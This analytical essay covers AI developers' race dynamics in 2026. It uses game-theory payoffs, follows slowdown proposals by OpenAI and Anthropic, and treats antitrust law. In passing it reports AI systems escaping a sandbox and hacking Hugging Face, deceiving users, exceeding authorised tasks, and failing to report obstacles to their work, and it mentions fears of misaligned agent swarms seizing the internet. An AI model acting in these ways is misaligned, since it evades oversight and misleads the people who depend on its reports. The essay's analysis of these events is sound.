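Greater shared risk can do the same without any penalty. If d rises to 11 and D to 22, a lone racer gets 9. Against a Fast rival, a developer gets −11 by going Slow and −12 by going Fast. In the table, two developers that both go Slow always get 10 each:

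| Version of the arms-race game | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17 | −3 | 4 | Fast |
| Penalty of 8 on a lone racer | 9 | −3 | 4 | Same as the rival |
| Penalty of 8 on every racer | 9 | −3 | −4 | Slow |
| d = 11, D = 22 | 9 | −11 | −12 | Slow |
| d = 11, D = 22, L = 15 | 9 | −16 | −12 | Same as the rival |

The last row adds fear of what the rival would do with its lead, which raises L from 10 to 15. Holding back alone now gives −16, so Fast is again the best reply to a Fast rival. The same increase in L would make the penalty on every racer too small, since it would have to exceed 12 to make Slow the best choice in all cases. So public fear of an accident gives a developer reason to hold back even if its rival does not, but public fear of living under the rival's rule removes that reason.

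As before, higher risk has this effect only if a second racer adds to the danger. A warning that anybody's superintelligence would kill everyone may therefore persuade developers to stop together but not persuade any of them to stop first.

Customers are more likely to impose the penalty on a company that races alone, since they can punish a reckless company only if a more careful one sells something similar. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, for example, some users left ChatGPT for Claude, whose maker had refused the government's terms. If both companies had accepted those terms, these users would have had no obvious alternative. Imposing the penalty on every company that races therefore usually requires a law.

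Industries have tried to impose their own penalties, with mixed results. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a similar programme, Responsible Care, which observers generally consider less successful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that the nuclear institute did better because a government regulator can monitor the scheme and punish operators.

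Even a legal penalty may fail in the most dangerous case. A court can't collect more than a company owns, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer that expects its lead to put it beyond the reach of the law.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer can also bargain with its rivals by making promises that reduce their fear. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to success first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

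If rivals believed this promise, a careful leader could slow down for safety checks without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. The leader would need less trust, since p for that one rival would be close to 1. But the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so the others learn nothing from it about what OpenAI would do with a lead of its own.

The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how likely they are to succeed, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Keeping the promise would be very expensive for its shareholders. Microsoft owns 27 percent of the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The foundation formally controls the company and could insist that it keep the promise, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors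 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists it, along with the rest of the charter, as surviving OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But in April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* without mentioning it. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". He also reserved the right to change the principles, though he promised to be open about it. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said these five principles guide its work.

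OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the promise, but it no longer seems to be guided by it. Late 2026 came close to the situation the charter describes. Anthropic, a company founded on safety, had the top-ranked model, and some forecasters expected superintelligence within a year or two, but OpenAI kept competing. It could answer that Anthropic is not the kind of project it had in mind or that success was still too uncertain. Nobody outside the company could prove it wrong, so rivals would be unwise to rely on the promise.

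### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause instead governs what the winner does with its profits. An AI company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Companies might agree to this before anyone knows who will win, because the promise costs them nothing unless their profits grow that large.

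The effect on a race depends on who receives the money. Suppose the winner in the arms-race game has to give up 8 of its gain of 10. If the money goes to the public, the winner's gain (G) falls to 2 but the loser's loss (L) stays at 10, which produces the same assurance game as a penalty on a lone racer. If the money goes to the losing developer, L also falls to 2, and Slow becomes the best choice whatever the other developer does. A donation to the public does less to calm a competitor than a payment to that competitor, but it is easier to defend.

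A windfall clause can be a binding contract, so it is more credible than a charter. But the company may try to get out of it once the profits are in sight. OpenAI's history is discouraging. In 2018 Altman was considering limiting investors' returns to 50 times their money. OpenAI later adopted such limits, then replaced them with ordinary shares in its 2025 restructuring because it wanted more investment. A clause also covers only money, so a government that fears military domination would not feel much safer if the dominant country promised it a share of the profits.

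### Letting outsiders inspect

Outside inspection is more credible because rivals don't have to take the leader's word for what it is doing. It could also change the payoffs if it gave them time to respond. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a developer that secretly goes Fast, early enough for its rival to go Fast too. In the arms-race game without penalties, a lone racer can then expect

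0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 17 = 6.6,

which is less than the 10 it would get if both went Slow. The developer that holds back can expect 2.6 instead of −3. This is an assurance game, and each side needs to be only about 29 percent sure that the other will go Slow.

These figures assume that a developer loses nothing in the time before inspectors raise the alarm. They also depend on catching cheats reliably, since secret racing becomes worthwhile again if the chance of detection falls below about 54 percent. If AI research speeds up enough to make a few weeks' head start decisive, occasional inspections won't be enough. Embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access inside a company, would have a better chance of noticing secret racing in time.

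Inspectors would also need to be independent of the company they inspect and able to report their findings without revealing its methods to competitors. They could then establish how capable a model is and whether the company is keeping to an agreed pace, but not what its owners would do with a decisive lead. A rival that mainly fears the leader's intentions would also want limits on the leader's power, such as giving outsiders a say in how it uses its most capable models.

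## The 2026 attempt by leading developers to slow down together

OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei would not join hands in February 2026, but by December both were proposing that AI companies slow down together. Anthropic had raised the idea in June, when it asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so Anthropic's concern about automated research predates that well-known accident.

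### The employees' statement

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the signature list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

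The statement asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, rather than for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who disagreed about whether the time had come could therefore both sign it. Employers could also support it easily because the request went to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

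Altman's remarks appear in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The headline refers to the signers' view that no company could risk slowing down alone. But the same is true in an assurance game, and the statement doesn't specify what a company would do if it knew its rivals were slowing down.

### OpenAI pauses training

Three weeks later OpenAI slowed down on its own. On 18 August Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical"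 level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI said it would secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research, which aims to make models act as people intend. Political pressure may also have influenced the decision, since Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.

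At the arms-race end of the scale, a developer never gains by holding back alone, so the pause suggests that OpenAI didn't think a few weeks of lost training would be decisive. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up, because the accounts of the pause come from the company itself, which could have restarted training without outsiders noticing. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, and Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it was using so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If chips were already scarce in August, OpenAI would have lost less by pausing training, because it could use some of the freed chips to serve customers.

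At a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though Siddiqui notes that it might be hard to get them to agree.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the next day, 12 September. Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. He wrote that two things had since convinced him to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

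Amodei also thought that extra time for research had become more valuable. When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling more dangerous ones. The models of 2026 could do both, and he thought another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

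His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take in order:

- Every frontier developer lets in embedded evaluators, from METR for example. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
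- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. An agreement among companies would need this step to expose secret racing. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn shows how useful such access can be, as well as its limits. In a November review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. But Anthropic's redactions limited what its rivals and the public could learn from METR's work.

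### What slowing down would cost

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim about commercial advantage is plausible if every company slows down equally. If the leader is three months ahead and all the companies halve their pace, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's commercial position is more secure than before.

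The part about the American lead is harder to defend if China doesn't slow down too. Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous capability in a year and China would reach it in 18 months. The United States could delay by at most six months before China got there first, and a delay that long would use up its lead. In November Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, the United States could delay by about a year at most on its own. A longer delay would require China to slow down as well, whether by agreement, because of export controls or because Chinese companies had fewer new American models to learn from.

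### Endorsements and an accord

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) also lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among its supporters. Such endorsements are weak evidence of what a company will do. In the assurance game from the first section, a developer that plans to race gets 8 if its rival holds back and 4 if its rival also races, so it has as much reason to praise restraint as one that intends to hold back.

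The companies made more definite promises at the White House on 29 September, when their leaders signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the signatories were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

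The accord commits each company to internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to read both internal and external auditors' reports. It says that turning these steps into law may make sense over time. Until then the accord is voluntary, or "morally binding", as Trump put it. He also planned to name one person and a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

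A company could carry out all of these measures and still train its next model as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Good controls would make accidents less likely, but in the two-developer game a lower accident risk (d) also makes racing more attractive. The auditors could offset this by showing each company what the others were doing, but under the accord their reports go to the audited company's own board.

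Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg emphasised several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. This suits a company that is worried about its customers and voters but doesn't want to slow down. Amodei was more guarded at the White House, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

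### A shelved model and four new ones

The day before the signing, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

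A company gives up more by shelving a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, than by endorsing an essay. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. OpenAI had a replacement about seven weeks later. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore seems to have kept OpenAI's standards from slipping without raising them much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

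Its competitors showed no sign of waiting. Google released four models in seven weeks, including Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same week as METR's report on its accelerating research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*). At release, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on one capability index and was three points behind on another, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

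These releases seem to count against the idea that one company's restraint encourages another's, but a model released in October was probably already in training when Amodei wrote his essay. If the companies did start to slow down in the autumn, the first sign would be later or smaller training runs, which outsiders can't see.

Talks about a common pace continued but hadn't produced a limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace the technology at all, and even harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

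### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei wrote a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that was more specific about what governments and Anthropic should do. It proposes legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The government could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

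Under the speed limit, a developer that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. If a company finished a better model every 60 days, for example, a 60-day wait would mean that its researchers always worked with the previous model. This would weaken the feedback that could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

Anthropic promised a shorter waiting period of 14 days, as an experiment, for each model that advances the frontier. In the example, its researchers could use the newest model for 46 days out of every 60. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic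 isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

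| Measure | Median delay to dangerous AI |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The figure of two or three days is so low because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. A run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are the midpoints of very wide ranges. Amodei and Lifland may both be right. Anthropic could lose customers by selling its next model six weeks late, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous systems arrive.

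Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85. Even if Anthropic were six model generations from a dangerous level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, six waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland also wants much more, but values the experiment as practice for a longer wait.

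### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI proposed a different plan at about the same time. In a company post, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safety measures. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

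The post argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and says that OpenAI's own pause in training hurt its competitive position. Under common rules, each company would know what its rivals had to do. But OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it, and rivals are most likely to disagree on these points. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Kaplan's post of 4 December, which included Anthropic's own loss curve, was also about how to measure capabilities for pacing. The companies had not agreed on a measure, but they were at least publishing figures that their rivals could dispute.

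### The joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic acted together on one matter in early December. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep data and messages secret, and the companies had told the US government. According to a New York Times story summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

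In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

This was cooperation over what to reveal, which is easier than cooperation over speed. Neither company could openly sell the findings, so neither lost much by keeping them secret, and both would have shared the blame if criminals had used them. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.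 This argument applies less strongly to AI capabilities in general, because building a new frontier model requires a very large number of chips, while others can rediscover a mathematical weakness with a good enough existing model.

### Promises and conduct

The table compares what the companies promised with what they had done by 5 December:

| Who and when | Promise or proposal | Depends on rivals? | Can outsiders check? | What happened |
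|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Pause frontier training | No | No | Paused, by its own account; GPT-6 Astra on sale by 11 September |
| OpenAI, September | Hold back a model that failed its tests | No | Partly, from published tests | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic, September | Let in embedded evaluators | No | Yes | Evaluators at work |
| Altman, Hassabis and Musk, September | Support for a coordinated slowdown | Yes | No, because nobody set a pace | No common limit; Google released four models in seven weeks |
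| Six companies, September | Controls, audits and board committees | No | Auditors can | Voluntary, with no limit on pace |
| Anthropic, November | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | No | Only evaluators inside | Start now planned for January |
| Anthropic, November | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research | No | Only evaluators inside | Announced as an experiment |
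| OpenAI, about 1 December | Stop at shared thresholds until safeguards are adequate | Yes | Not until someone defines the thresholds | Proposed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December | Restrict access to findings in cryptography | A joint promise | No | Restricted, by their own account |

The steps the companies took alone were mostly brief or undemanding. They left the more demanding measures to a law or an agreement that would also bind their rivals. The clearest example is Anthropic's waiting period, because Anthropic wants the law to require one four to six times as long as the one it adopted. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted credit for restraint and expected no agreement.

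Embedded evaluators are the best way to tell these companies apart. By November OpenAI also had evaluators, whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded". If they can confirm that a company is keeping promises that are easy to keep, rivals will have more reason to trust it with a harder one.

### Objections to the plan

Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. When the first essay came out, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies equally to all developers protects the leader, as the example of the three-month lead shows.

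Chen shares the common worry that safety rules favour large companies over small ones, and reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

Amodei can answer that he wants elected governments to set the rules, but Anthropic's earlier proposals were less reassuring. In October, critics obtained a leaked draft of the company's proposed federal bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026)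 strongly agrees with him on these points.

Mowshowitz objects more to the strategy behind the essays. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. But he acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed.

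Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that any slowdown helps China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which it would keep while it slowed down. Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

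### What moved the companies

Public fear doesn't explain the timing very well, since most Americans already wanted slower development months before the companies acted. OpenAI paused after an accident of its own. Amodei publicly supported slowing down after the year's incidents and the jump in research speed, which fits the reasons he gave, but his essay also appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

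Executives may worry more about what the public would do after a disaster. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report from October that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They expected no regulation to pass before such an event, but were trying to educate members of Congress to influence the rules that would follow. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios, none of which it considered inevitable.

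If that report is right, fear of the public and fear of accidents are partly the same motive. An accident would hurt a company more if angry voters then shut down its business. It would also hurt the company's rivals, since new laws would probably cover all of them, so each developer has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful.

There is also some evidence of commercial motives. OpenAI ran short of chips around the time of its pause, and Anthropic called for a slowdown when it was ahead. Anthropic also clearly did not have to sacrifice its share price to delay. It raised a record $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November, but its shares fell below the $83 issue price the following week (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). On the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, although one day's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought about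 the delay.

The companies' proposed rules are slightly better evidence. Anthropic's waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it mainly restricts the leader, which was Anthropic when it made the promise. OpenAI's thresholds would also stop the leader first, but OpenAI was in second place. On this point, Anthropic's proposal is harder to explain by self-interest than OpenAI's.

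The companies' later behavior could make their motives easier to tell apart. A company that slows down to calm the public should lose interest when press coverage fades. One that fears accidents should also hold back where the public can't see, for instance by not using a dangerous model in its own research, and embedded evaluators could check whether it does. A company with commercial motives should hold back when chips are scarce or it is ahead, and stop when a rival overtakes it. The lead has been changing every few weeks, so Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to keep its 14-day wait while it is behind.

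## Competition law and agreements between rivals

Competition law allows Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to wait, a court might treat them as a cartel, no matter how much safer the wait made AI. The measures that the companies left to a future agreement in 2026 therefore carry the greatest legal risk.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

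Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition (or antitrust) law, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal in themselves ("per se"), and companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

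Both standards require an agreement. A company that slows down by itself doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals then slow down for their own reasons.

A joint pause is the hardest agreement to defend, because companies that agree to stop developing or releasing products are limiting output. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) points out that firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Shared safety tests are easier to defend because they don't stop companies from selling their products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models, but only those already on the market. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

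Exchanges of safety information would probably also come under the rule of reason, and their legality would depend on the content. Sharing a method for detecting deception in models does little to weaken competition. Sharing prices or release dates is riskier, because rivals who know each other's plans can coordinate without an agreement. This complicates a pacing agreement, in which each company most wants to know how fast the others are training. An outside evaluator could reduce the risk by telling each company only whether its rivals are within the limit.

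Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four kinds of pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in 2023. The table adds joint tests and exchanges of information:

| Arrangement | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with one auditor, who can tell all of them to pause | Uncertain, with a fair argument for the rule of reason |
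| The companies sign a pause agreement | May be illegal in itself |
| A law requires the pause | Lawful |
| The companies develop and run safety tests together | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| The companies exchange safety information | Rule of reason, risky if it includes prices or release plans |

### One pause agreement, step by step

Suppose three American developers, A, B and C, make most of the frontier models. They sign a contract under which an outside tester examines every new model. If a model can carry out a major cyberattack without human help, all three must stop training models of similar capability for up to 90 days. B's model fails the test, all three stop, and a customer sues.

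The customer first has to prove an agreement, which is easy because the companies signed one.

The court then chooses a standard. The customer argues that a promise not to build products limits output and is illegal in itself. The companies reply that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to arrangements they have little experience with, or where a product couldn't exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court applied it in a 1984 case about televised college football because teams need common rules to have a game to sell, though the colleges still lost. A, B and C would struggle to make the second argument because they were selling frontier models before they signed the contract. If the court decides that the promise is illegal in itself, the companies will lose whatever their evidence about cyberattacks.

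Under the rule of reason, the customer would show that the three companies control most of the market and that buyers had to wait for better models. The companies would then have to show a benefit, but safety might not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A, B and C would therefore do better to argue that the pause benefits customers within the market by giving them more reliable products than to argue that competition makes AI dangerous.

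Even then, the customer could argue that a milder measure would have worked, such as B stopping alone while A and C tested their own models. The companies would have to show that A or C would otherwise have reached the same dangerous capability before anyone had a safeguard.

If the companies lose in court, they owe triple damages. Suppose 20 million subscribers each lost $5 of value, or $100 million in total. The companies would owe $300 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from C, even if C is the smallest. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation would deter companies even from agreements that courts might uphold.

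In the two-developer game, this risk lowers the payoff from both developers going Slow, which is the outcome the agreement is supposed to produce. In the assurance game, each developer's payoff is only 2 higher when both go Slow than when it races against a Slow rival, so a contract with an expected legal cost of more than 2 makes racing the better choice. The problem doesn't arise at the utility end of the scale, where each developer goes Slow without a contract.

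### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. They are seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged coordination.

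The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on press reports and the companies' public statements. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the proposal and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Stan reports that they also use Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation, which the plaintiffs present as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

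Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement, because the replies set no pace and no date. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a similar complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because acting alike doesn't by itself suggest a deal. Google's four releases in seven weeks this autumn also make it harder to argue that customers lost anything. The plaintiffs' best evidence is a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, so the case may depend on what they discussed.

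None of the four companies had replied to the Associated Press by 19 September, and as of 20 September the case had not gone beyond the complaint. Defendants in such cases usually ask the judge to dismiss the suit before they have to hand over internal documents. If this suit gets past that stage, the plaintiffs could demand records of the companies' talks.

### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked for only "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business, is a barrier against competitors, so the administration was in effect accusing the companies of wanting to use safety to keep others out.

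In September, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since an antitrust exemption could cover the time before Congress passes a law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. A senior American official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

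A bill for an exemption already existed when Amodei wrote his essay. Representative Bob Latta had proposed similar wording in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put an exemption in the annual defence bill.

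Schiff and Banks' bill would protect companies when they share information and help each other to reduce certain dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, theft by hostile states, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, if the companies first told the Justice Department which danger they were addressing and what they would restrict. They would not need the department's approval.

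If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a well-meant agreement that was likely to increase the danger.

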